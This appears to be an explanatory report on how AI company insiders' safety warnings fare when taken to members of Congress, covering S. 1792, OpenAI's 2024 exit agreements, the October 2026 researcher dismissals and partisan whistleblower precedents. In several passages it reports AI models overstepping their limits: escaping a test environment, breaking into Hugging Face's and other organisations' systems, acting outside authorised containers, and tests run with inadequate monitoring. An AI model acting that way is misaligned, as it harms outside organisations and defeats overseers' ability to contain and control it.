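# Partisan risk in taking AI safety warnings to individual members of Congress

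## How an AI company insider's warning reaches a member of Congress

People who work at AI companies sometimes learn things about the safety of their employers' systems that nobody outside the company knows. These insiders, who may be current or former employees or contractors, can come to believe that the company is neglecting a danger and that complaining to managers achieves nothing. One remedy is to tell Congress, which often means telling an aide to one senator or representative. A single politician may not be a good first recipient for a technical warning, because the warning is at its core a claim that evidence can check, such as that a model failed a safety test one time in ten, while the politician has to win elections and keep a party happy.

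One reason to take a warning to a member of Congress is that Congress otherwise finds out little about AI companies. In 2025 Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a bill to protect AI insiders from retaliation. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), published by Coons's office, quotes Coons as complaining that tech companies know far more about the harms of their products than regulators or independent researchers do, and Grassley as saying that whistleblowers help Congress keep pace with the industry. An insider needs to persuade only one of 535 offices, and that member can then put the insider's question to a chief executive in public. The member can also ask about conduct that breaks no law, which an enforcement agency may have no power to address. Firing an insider a senator listens to also does a company more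 harm than firing one without that access.

A member who receives information or documents from an insider can release them selectively, publishing the part that makes the best headline and holding back the rest. The member can also use the warning to argue for something else, such as subsidies for American chipmakers or a campaign against the other party's donors in Silicon Valley. Many people take the messenger's party as a cue to whether the message is true, so they may soon see a finding about a model's behaviour as a Democratic or Republican one. None of this requires bad faith. For example, a member who sincerely thinks that China is the main danger in AI will pick out the pages about China.

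Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, credits whistleblower tips with nearly $53 billion, around 70% of the civil fraud money that the US government recovered from 1987 to 2023. This is good evidence that insiders' knowledge has value, but it barely supports the idea that politicians are the right people to receive it, because those tips went to prosecutors under a law that pays people for bringing them.

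### Personal offices and committees

Every member of Congress has a personal office. A House member can employ up to 18 permanent staff there, split between Washington and the home district, and senators' offices are larger. Staff answer constituents, prepare for votes and deal with the press, and the aide who covers AI usually covers several other subjects. The office can write to a company, put out a press release, draft a bill or ask a federal agency for an explanation, but it cannot make a private company reply.

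A committee is a group of members from both parties that handles a subject assigned by the House or Senate. It has its own lawyers and investigators, holds hearings, and can issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or produce documents. A company that defies a subpoena risks prosecution for contempt. The committee that handles a bill may not be the one an outsider expects. Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the Senate sent the bill on AI insiders to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) because the bill is a kind of employment law.

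The majority party in each chamber controls its committees. One of the party's senior members on each committee becomes the chair, who decides which hearings to hold, invites most of the witnesses and directs the larger share of the staff. Some chairs can issue a subpoena alone, while others need a committee vote or the consent of the ranking member, the minority party's senior member on the committee. Minority members can question witnesses, ask to call a few of their own, write letters and publish reports, but they cannot schedule an ordinary hearing or make a company hand over documents against the majority's wishes.

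The Senate minority can obstruct legislation, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to move forward. Democrats blocked a defence bill this way in July 2026 (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The minority cannot use this power to make an AI company hand over a test report.

A letter to a company therefore carries more force when a committee chair signs it, because a subpoena could follow. Minority members have less formal power and can back a letter only with publicity, so they have a stronger reason to publish.

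Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and Dille (2026) notes in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that they take over the majority in January. Republican chairs will then lose their power to subpoena companies. An insider who gives documents to a committee in December 2026 should expect different people to be running the inquiry within weeks. Any subpoena a House committee has issued also lapses when the old Congress ends.

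### From the insider to a letter, a press release or a hearing

A careful insider first consults a lawyer, who reads the employment and severance agreements and works out which documents the insider may lawfully keep or hand over. Trade-secret law is one risk. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting a suspected violation of law. The immunity may not cover a warning that a model failed a safety test, because the failure may not involve a violation.

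The lawyer then calls an aide, often without naming the client. They discuss whether the office will learn the insider's name, whether it may show the documents to outside experts or the other party, and whether it will give notice before anything becomes public. Any agreement they reach rests mostly on trust, because the Constitution leaves members largely free to publish what they receive.

Next the aide tries to find out whether the warning is true. Staff can compare documents, interview the insider and ask a friendly academic for an opinion. They can usually confirm that a test report is genuine more easily than that its conclusion is right, and a personal office cannot rerun the test. A committee with investigators does better, though few of those investigators have trained an AI model.

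The member then decides what to do with the warning. The quickest option is a letter to the company with questions and a deadline, which the office can also send to reporters that afternoon. A press release needs no reply from anyone. A hearing takes longer and requires the chair's agreement, but it lets the insider speak at length and members of both parties ask questions. The member can also pass the material to an agency or a committee, or do nothing with it. The disclosure tends to get shorter at each hand-off. The lawyer removes risky material, the aide removes whatever is hard to follow, and by the time a reporter quotes the member's letter, a long technical file may have become two sentences.

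In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, about the company's nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements. According to Luskin, they alleged that the agreements required staff to seek approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower payment. Senator Chuck Grassley's office obtained the letter. His office says he also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that year to raise concerns about the agreements. OpenAI says it has since corrected them. The following May, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

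Grassley was in the minority in 2024, so the episode is some evidence that a senator without a chair's powers can get a matter noticed. It is harder to tell how much the letter to Altman influenced the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, attribute OpenAI's retreat over a departing researcher's non-disparagement agreement to media coverage. The case is also easier than the one in the opening question. The insiders had written to a regulator about the wording of contracts, which any lawyer on a senator's staff can judge. An aide would find it much harder to judge a claim about how a model behaves under test.

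### Whom and what S. 1792 would protect

The bill that followed was S. 1792, the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with fellow Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri, and Democrats Coons of Delaware, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Brian Schatz of Hawaii. Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, took up the companion bill in the House.

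The bill would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish current and former employees and independent contractors for passing certain information to certain recipients. Inside the company, the recipients are the worker's supervisor and colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. Outside it, they are the Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement agencies and "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress". The bill would therefore protect a report to a single member on the same terms as a report to a committee, whether that member is a first-term representative in the minority or the chair of the committee in charge of the subject.

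The list does not include journalists or the public. S. 1792 would not protect an insider who emails a test report to a newspaper, but it would protect one who gives the same report to a senator, even if the senator's office passed it to that newspaper the next day. In effect, the bill would make it safer to reach the press through a politician than directly. Its prohibitions apply only to employers, so it would not require a member who receives a disclosure to verify it, keep the source's name confidential or show the material to the other party.

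The bill protects reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system, and reports of an "AI violation". The U.S. Senate text defines an AI violation as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers are protected if they reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong.

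The second half of that definition makes the bill unusual. LawAI, a legal research institute, regards it as the most important part because it protects people who can point to a danger but not to a broken law. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether current law would protect an employee who had seen this coming and told the government. The Whistleblower Protection Act already protects federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger, but it does not cover private companies, whose staff mostly have protection only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets a higher bar, requiring a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries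 or $1 billion in damage.

Read strictly, the bill protects reports that a company failed to respond to a danger, not reports of the danger alone. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, counts this as a limit on the bill. A researcher who reports an alarming test result while managers are still deciding what to do might face an argument in court over whether any failure had yet occurred, although the reasonable-belief standard would help. Luskin wants the definition to include cases where a company skips its own safety procedures, and gives OpenAI's rushed testing of its GPT-4 Omni model in 2024 as an example. That change would suit technical warnings, because an aide can check whether a company followed a written procedure without having to judge the model.

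A worker who suffers retaliation would complain first to the Secretary of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the Secretary did not decide within 180 days. A worker who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first. The protection would cover only a "lawful act" of providing information, so an insider who broke the law to obtain documents could lose it.

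### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

None of this is law. In 2025, 22 groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of HELP, to support S. 1792. LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, still listed the May 2025 referral to HELP as the latest action.

Grassley and Coons then tried another route, filing an amendment on 24 June 2026 to the annual defence authorisation bill, which often carries other measures because Congress passes it nearly every year. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as nearly identical to those of S. 1792. They say it adds contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it as amendment 6115, one of more than 200 that senators filed that day, each "ordered to lie on the table". In the Senate, that phrase means that an amendment has been neither rejected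 nor advanced, and that a senator can call it up later.

Senate Democrats then blocked the defence bill in mid-July over the war with Iran, a dispute unrelated to AI. A week later the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that House leaders also arranged to attach a disputed voter-identification measure to it. When *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two versions in mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but only a committee had passed the Senate's. The whistleblower amendment has sponsors from both parties, but it is waiting on one of the year's most partisan bills. No news outlet appears to have reported a vote on the amendment since August. It could still become law without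 a vote of its own, because senior members of the two armed services committees usually negotiate a final text late in the year and can include or omit such provisions.

The third proposal is the draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan and two more members from each party released for comment in June 2026, before formally introducing it. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years and move the frontier-safety rules and whistleblower standards of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still called it a draft and rated S. 1792 the stronger proposal. Most of the opposition is to the override, so the whistleblower provisions depend on the outcome of a dispute between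 Congress and the states.

Semafor reported in September that another bill, which Klobuchar was negotiating with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, was the only AI safety measure with a chance of passing before 2027. Its text was not public at the time, and Cruz said it was meant to address catastrophic biological and nuclear risks.

Whistleblower protections do pass as standalone bills. In May, the Senate approved S. 4631 without objection (Congressional Record, 2026). It protects whistleblowers at federal contractors from reprisals ordered by government employees. Newsroom America reported that House leaders had scheduled a contractor bill with the same title for the week of 30 November. The contractor legislation is separate from S. 1792, but the two are easy to confuse in headlines.

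Any of these bills that has not become law by early January 2027 expires with the outgoing Congress, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. If reintroduced, S. 1792 would probably go back to HELP, this time under a Democratic chair. Grassley, its lead sponsor, would no longer chair Judiciary, and Coons would be in the majority. Until Congress passes such a bill, no federal law written for AI workers covers an insider who takes a warning to a member.

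## What a member's support can do for an insider

No federal statute protects AI insiders who take a warning to a member of Congress, so they depend on what that member can do personally. The member can draw attention to the warning, send the company written questions, create a public record of the exchange, make punishing the insider riskier for the company, and press an agency to investigate. A member acting alone can compel very little of this. Most of the effect comes from publicity or from a company's wish to avoid it.

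### What a member can force and what depends on publicity

Attention is the easiest help for a member to give. An aide can send a document to a reporter in minutes, and the reporter will probably take it more seriously than the same document from an unknown engineer. Often the member amplifies a story that journalists already have. The Washington Post was the first to report the OpenAI insiders' July 2024 letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Grassley's office then gave a copy to the Associated Press, and ABC News ran the AP's story as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter got more coverage and a Republican senator's endorsement, but neither obliged OpenAI or the SEC to do anything.

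Written questions put more pressure on a company. A chief executive can leave an employee's memo unanswered for months, but a letter from a member of Congress comes with a deadline, and the member usually publishes it on their website. The deadline has no legal force without a subpoena. The federal laws against lying to Congress and obstructing its inquiries also offer limited help, because for this kind of inquiry they mainly protect work that a committee has authorised. A company that sends one senator a misleading answer probably risks embarrassment more than prosecution.

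A letter from members of Congress can get a company to disclose some information without getting everything they ask for. On 10 August 2026, Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which the companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. Both companies replied. According to the press release *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Casar's office, OpenAI's answer revealed significant security errors, including poor isolation of the systems under test. But neither company released the logs he wanted, and he complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions, including how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container. OpenAI had given outside investigators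 six days of supervised access, but Casar (2026) told the company in a follow-up letter that this was not public release.

Logs matter most for a technical warning because they would let an outside expert check the company's version of events. Casar got descriptions of what had happened but little of the evidence behind them. He and 18 others had to ask the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule a hearing where they could question the chief executives, according to *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), also from Rep. Greg Casar's office.

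A public record is the one thing a member can create without anyone's cooperation. Once a company has put an assurance in writing, other people can compare it with what the company does later. In July 2024 OpenAI told a group of senators that its employee handbook prohibited retaliation and let staff report concerns to any government agency. Eight days later two Massachusetts Democrats, Warren and Trahan (2024), quoted the assurance back to Sam Altman and asked whether the handbook or the employment contract would prevail if they conflicted, which an employee's lawyer would want to know. Such a record is of little use if nobody checks it later, and company lawyers draft these replies knowing that somebody might.

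The claim that a member protects the insider is harder to establish. Neither a member nor a committee can order a company to reinstate an employee or pay lost wages. A member can only make the dismissal hurt the company in other ways, through hostile headlines, awkward questions from customers, trouble recruiting safety researchers and a cooler reception for its lobbyists. This can deter a dismissal only if the employer knows beforehand that the insider has a member's attention. If the office keeps the insider's name secret, the insider may be safer, but because of the secrecy rather than the member's standing.

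Many agencies can issue subpoenas and impose penalties, which a single member cannot do. They also depend on Congress for their budgets and often on the Senate to confirm their leaders, so they have more reason than a private company to answer a member's letter. The agency still decides whether to act. AIWI notes in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the 2024 complaint, despite the senators' interest.

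Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, in autumn 2026, California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither step has any visible link to a request from a member of Congress.

### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

The dates in the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's contracts are evidence against counting it as a success for congressional letters, even though a senator wrote to the company, the company promised reform and a bill followed.

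OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused, or who signed and then broke the terms, risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign when he left. On 11 May he wrote on the online forum LessWrong that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later put it at $1.7 million to $2 million. Events then moved quickly:

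| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May | Vox reports on the exit agreements |
| 18 May | Altman says OpenAI will not cancel former employees' vested equity |
| 23 May | OpenAI releases most former staff from the non-disparagement terms and says it will drop them from its exit paperwork |
| 1 July | Insiders write to the chair of the SEC |
| 12 and 13 July | The Washington Post reports on rushed safety testing and on the SEC complaint |
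| 19 July | Grassley's staff ask OpenAI for records; they ask again on 29 July |
| 22 July | Five other senators write to Altman |
| 31 July | OpenAI answers the five, adding that it sent staff a further notice in July and updated its documents |
| 1 August | Grassley writes to Altman |
| 8 August | Warren and Trahan write to Altman |
| October | OpenAI publishes its policy on raising concerns |

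OpenAI's main retreat came on 23 May, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported the company's message to former staff. Grassley's letter came ten weeks later, so it cannot have caused the change. Vox's reporting and the anger of OpenAI's employees are a much better explanation.

Grassley (2024) signed the letter as ranking member of the Budget Committee and gave OpenAI two weeks to answer three questions. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, with records of each request, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. A spokeswoman replied through the press that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and had since updated its documents,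 according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Her reply answered the first question but did not include the documents, which Grassley's staff said they were still waiting for, and it gave no figures for the other two. Those figures mattered most, since a count of refused requests would show whether the agreements had kept anyone from talking to the government.

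The changes that OpenAI made in July are harder to attribute. By the end of that month the insiders had gone to the SEC, the Post had published its stories, Grassley's aides had called twice and five senators had written. Any of these could have prompted the second notice to staff. Grassley's published letter could not have, because OpenAI told the five senators about the notice the day before the letter was published.

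The five senators' letter is a better test of what questions can achieve, because it included precise demands and OpenAI answered it. Four Democrats and an independent signed the letter, which Sen. Schatz's office (2024) published. In two of its 12 questions, they asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements and to drop any other terms that could punish critics, such as a power to shut former staff out of tender offers. Tender offers are organised sales of a private company's shares, and often the main chance for staff to turn shares into cash.

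OpenAI replied in nine days, well before the deadline. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that the company pledged not to enforce its non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, an exception it had also made in May. On tender offers, it repeated that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which did not answer the senators' question. In the signed letter, the company mostly restated positions it had already taken.

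Anthropic is a rough comparison. In July 2024, after public discussion of similar terms in its severance agreements, one of its co-founders said that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. Anthropic apparently did this without a letter from Congress. This is only one case, but it suggests that public criticism alone could have led to most of the changes OpenAI made.

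Grassley's letter made a larger difference in Congress. OpenAI's promise bound only OpenAI, which could reverse it. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that the promise left in place the law that had allowed such contracts, so any other AI company could propose similar ones. Grassley's bill, S. 1792, would close that gap, and his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives the 2024 letter as background. His interest may also have attracted more insiders. In remarks published by his office (2025), he said that AI whistleblowers had come to him to say that things were not right. If that pattern holds, a member's support for one insider helps later insiders more than the one who first asked for help.

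### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. After the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership, the company repeated the charge and said it had investigated thoroughly before deciding, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

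The fired researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). They also warned that the dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They deny ever sharing confidential OpenAI information with anyone outside the company.

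The two accounts differ on a fact that is hard to check from outside. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had disappearing messages switched on. If the messages are gone, neither side may be able to prove what they contained. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company might reasonably want to protect. It is also possible that both accounts are honest and that OpenAI counts more information as sensitive than the researchers count as confidential.

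An insider's legal protection depends on who receives the disclosure. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, said that current law protects California whistleblowers who go to the government, to law enforcement or to someone inside the company. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to a private safety group and thought there probably should not be one. S. 1792 would not protect those disclosures either, and under it an insider with the same information would have been much safer sending it to Casar than to Greenblatt. OpenAI's own policy (OpenAI, 2026) bars retaliation and affirms the right to report to government agencies. It names four agencies as examples but does not mention Congress.

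Within days, Casar called the dismissals "outrageous", wrote that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and promised to demand transparency. The researchers had not yet commented in public, and nobody outside knew what they had shared. Bullock, with the same information, declined to take a side until he knew more. An insider might well prefer Casar's response, but a member who commits early to one account will find it harder to change position if the facts contradict it, and will be less useful afterwards as a witness to what happened.

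The formal letter of 29 October was more careful. Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote of "apparent whistleblowers" and acknowledged OpenAI's explanation, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). The letter contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November. The signatories asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

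The letter also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's reply to Casar's August letter had not mentioned these warnings, and the members could show that omission only because of the earlier exchange.

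The members also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place, which went well beyond the treatment of employees. In September, Casar had introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to his office's *Press Releases*. A person can consistently support all of these positions, but someone who opposes a pause now has a reason to be suspicious of the questions about the dismissals, which they might otherwise have supported.

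It is unclear whether OpenAI answered by 13 November. No Republican signed the letter, and no Republican office appears to have taken up the dismissals in public, though private inquiries could have gone unnoticed. Grassley's aides, for instance, contacted OpenAI twice in July 2024, and his letter disclosed this only afterwards. Republicans were not all indifferent to the company's conduct, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in September that OpenAI's management needed to take responsibility for its agents' hacks.

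### When publicity makes an insider a larger target

Attention from a member of Congress can hurt the insider. A member's letter tends to contain details, and the company can often work out which few employees knew them. The insider may then be drawn publicly into a political fight, and later employers may be wary of hiring them. A letter from Congress could also do little about subtle retaliation, such as a dull assignment or a missed promotion. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes an AI worker who expected official reporting channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The quote comes from an anonymous survey for which AIWI gives no sample size or percentages, so it doesn't show how common this fear is.

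Publicity can help people whom the employer has already identified. Kokotajlo had little left to hide when Vox described his case, and according to AIWI, OpenAI contacted him within three hours of publication. Altman made his promise about vested equity the next day. Press coverage did this without help from Congress, but a member can sometimes provide the same kind of exposure.

The later careers of insiders who spoke out are also somewhat reassuring. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names, and AIWI has tracked their careers since. Two now work at Anthropic, including William Saunders, who testified to the Senate that September. Two more run AI research organisations. Neel Nanda, the only one of the seven still employed at a company the letter addressed,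 kept his job at Google DeepMind and leads a team there.

This is a favourable sample, however. Six of the seven had already left, and experienced AI researchers find new jobs easily. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. They evidently thought being known would endanger them more than it would protect them, and they could judge this better than any outsider.

An insider's best course depends heavily on what the employer knows. An insider the company has not identified has the most to lose from a dramatic press release, and should want the member to ask questions broad enough that dozens of employees could have prompted them. One the company already suspects has less to lose from publicity and may gain from a public supporter. If the company has already dismissed the insider, a member's letter comes too late to deter the dismissal, but it may still affect a settlement,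 a new employer's opinion or the company's treatment of the next insider.

The 2026 case offers little evidence that congressional attention deters dismissals. When OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, Casar had been pressing the company about security for almost two months, and his second deadline had passed about two weeks earlier. Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, the subject of Casar's questions. But no member is known to have been backing the three individually before their dismissal. And if OpenAI's account is right, a member's interest should not have protected them, because companies need to be able to enforce reasonable confidentiality rules even against people with political support.

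Support probably also puts more pressure on a company when it comes from both parties. Between 22 July and 1 August 2024 OpenAI received letters from four Democrats, an independent and a Republican, so it could not dismiss the complaint as one party's cause. In October 2026 the researchers' visible supporters in Congress all belonged to the House minority, so OpenAI had less reason to expect trouble from a committee chair. That changes in January, when a Democratic chair could repeat Casar's questions and back them with a subpoena. OpenAI would then find the researchers' case much harder to ignore, though the case would be no stronger than it was in October.

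## The two-party tradition of protecting whistleblowers, and where it has failed

Insiders who want support from both parties can appeal to a shared tradition of protecting whistleblowers. Republicans and Democrats have written whistleblower laws together for decades, and few politicians openly oppose whistleblowers. But members risk nothing by defending a source who embarrasses the other party, so the tradition's value depends on how they act when a disclosure hurts their own side.

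The tradition is unwritten, and members of Congress mostly invoke it when they accuse each other of breaking it. Their accusations are based on four rules that an outsider can check.

| Rule | What to check |
|---|---|
| Judge the information, not the source's politics | Did the member test the claim before praising or dismissing the person? |
| Keep the source's identity private | Did the member name the source, or press others to, without consent? |
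| Defend people whose disclosures hurt one's own party | Did the member object when allies attacked or punished the source? |
| Give both parties' staff access | Did the other party's staff get the documents and interviews in time to use them? |

A member can follow all four rules and still decide that a disclosure is mistaken. Privacy and shared access can conflict, because a source who distrusts one party may ask the other not to share anything with it.

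### The caucus, the annual resolution and the statutes

The Senate has a Whistleblower Protection Caucus, an informal group without a committee's powers. Grassley co-chairs it with Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. In a letter to President Trump, Grassley said he had founded it to encourage colleagues to strengthen the law and to recognise the sacrifices whistleblowers make.

In October 2025, Senators Chuck Grassley and Ron Wyden filed a joint Supreme Court brief about "duty speech", meaning reports of wrongdoing that federal employees make as part of their normal jobs. According to Grassley's office (2026), these employees had come to face a harder test for proving retaliation than other whistleblowers. In March 2026, Grassley introduced a bill to restore the ordinary test, with Wyden as its cosponsor (Government Executive, 2026). The same problem could easily arise for safety testers at AI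 companies, whose job is to report failures, but the bill covers only federal employees.

Each year the Senate also names 30 July National Whistleblower Appreciation Day. The resolution cites ten sailors and marines who reported misconduct in 1777, before the Bill of Rights (U.S. Senate, *Designating July 30, 2026, as 'National Whistleblower Appreciation Day'* (2026)). The 2026 version had eight sponsors from each party, and BillTrack50 (2026) shows that the Senate agreed to it by unanimous consent on the day Grassley submitted it. Unanimous consent means only that no senator objected, and sponsoring the resolution does not commit a senator to act in any particular case.

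The statutes have more force. Since 1912 the Lloyd–La Follette Act has guaranteed federal employees the right to give information to either house of Congress, a committee or a single member. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which Grassley sponsored, shields them from reprisal, and Congress strengthened it in 2012. At the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2023), Rep. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, said he had written the 2012 law with Jim Jordan of Ohio and others, and that the House had passed it unanimously. At the same hearing, Jordan and the Democrats argued bitterly over who counted as a whistleblower.

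The same members of Congress could agree on a whistleblower law and then fight over its use. When they vote on the law, they don't know whose secrets it will expose, and each party expects to be out of the White House before long and to want sources inside the government. By the time a whistleblower appears, everyone knows which party the disclosure will hurt.

### The Ukraine complaint

In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a formal complaint about a phone call in which President Trump had asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Several Republicans questioned the officer's standing. Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina said the officer was not really a whistleblower and had offered hearsay, according to Whistleblower Network News. Jordan and Senator Lindsey Graham joined Trump in arguing that the officer's identity should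 be made public.

Grassley, then chair of the Senate Finance Committee, disagreed with them in public. On 1 October he said that the officer appeared to have followed the law and "ought to be heard out and protected", as Euronews (2019) reported. He added that the law draws no distinction between first-hand and second-hand knowledge, and that politicians should respect a request for confidentiality. He defended the officer despite having "serious concerns" about the substance of the complaint, as he recalled in *Whistleblowers*, a 2025 floor speech. This is probably the clearest case of a senator upholding the rules at some political risk, since the president was popular with Grassley's voters.

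Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, instead urged reporters at a Trump rally in November 2019 to print the officer's name. During the impeachment trial in January 2020 he submitted a question containing a name that some conservative outlets had published, and Chief Justice John Roberts, who was presiding, refused to read it aloud. Days later Paul said the name in a speech on the Senate floor. He argued that no law forbade him to do so and that an accused president should be able to confront his accuser.

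The Constitution protects what members say in debate, so nobody could sue or prosecute Paul for the speech, and the Senate did not punish him. His argument about confronting the accuser was weaker by then. The White House had released its own record of the call and other officials had testified about it under oath, so the officer's identity added little to either side's evidence. The episode shows that an insider's anonymity in Congress depends on the restraint of every member who learns the name, including members the insider never approached.

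Democrats guarded the officer's identity, though the complaint helped their case. They did less well at sharing access with Republicans. Before filing, the officer had approached an aide to the Democratic-led House Intelligence Committee, who gave the sound advice to find a lawyer and go to the inspector general. But the committee's chair, Adam Schiff, later said on television that the committee had not spoken directly with the whistleblower. Republicans learned of the contact from the press and used it to portray the whole complaint as a Democratic operation.

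In another floor speech, *Whistleblowers*, in October 2019, Grassley said that many of the Democrats expressing concern for whistleblowers had shown less of it under the previous administration. He welcomed their concern and hoped it would last.

### The FBI employees

Republicans won the House in 2022 and created a subcommittee under Jordan to investigate what they called the weaponisation of the federal government against conservatives. Jordan said dozens of FBI whistleblowers had come forward. In March 2023 Democratic staff published a report on the first three witnesses Republicans interviewed, George Hill, Garret O'Boyle and Stephen Friend. The Hill's *Judiciary Democrats go after GOP 'whistleblowers' in FBI probes* quotes the report's conclusion that the three "are not, in fact, 'whistleblowers'".

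Some of the Democrats' reasons were fair. Whistleblower law generally protects evidence of wrongdoing rather than disagreement with policy, and the staff found no evidence that the FBI had broken the law. Other reasons concerned the witnesses more than their information. The report stressed that they had little first-hand knowledge. Republicans had raised the same objection against the Ukraine officer, and Grassley had called it legally irrelevant. The report also said that the witnesses had taken money from an ally of Trump, according to Salon (2023). Such a payment is a reason to check a witness's claims more carefully, but it doesn't determine whether the law protects him.

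O'Boyle and Friend testified in public on 18 May 2023 with a third FBI employee, Marcus Allen. The day before, according to PBS, the FBI disclosed that it had revoked two of the three men's security clearances over how their views of the January 6 attack on the Capitol had affected their work. Rep. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, told Jordan that "the agency" had determined that the men were not whistleblowers, but the agency was the employer they accused of retaliation. Tristan Leavitt, a lawyer whose group represented them, replied that the law protects a reasonable belief and does not require an official finding first. He added that the Justice Department's inspector general was already investigating Friend's and Allen's claims.

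Republicans broke the access rule at the same hearing. Allen had spoken only to Republican staff, and Jordan refused to give Democrats the interview, saying Allen did not want them to have it. Rep. Dan Goldman, a New York Democrat, read out a House rule giving every member access to committee records and asked where it made an exception for whistleblowers. Jordan answered that the committee could decide. After a break, Allen told the subcommittee that he did not object to both sides reading the interview and had only wanted to keep Democratic staff from leaking parts of it before he could respond. Goldman complained that this was little help in the middle of the hearing and asked Jordan to give Democrats all the committee's material on the witnesses. Jordan overruled him, and Republicans set aside his appeal by 8 votes to 5. Issa pointed out that Democrats had received half the questioning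 time in the long interviews with O'Boyle and Friend.

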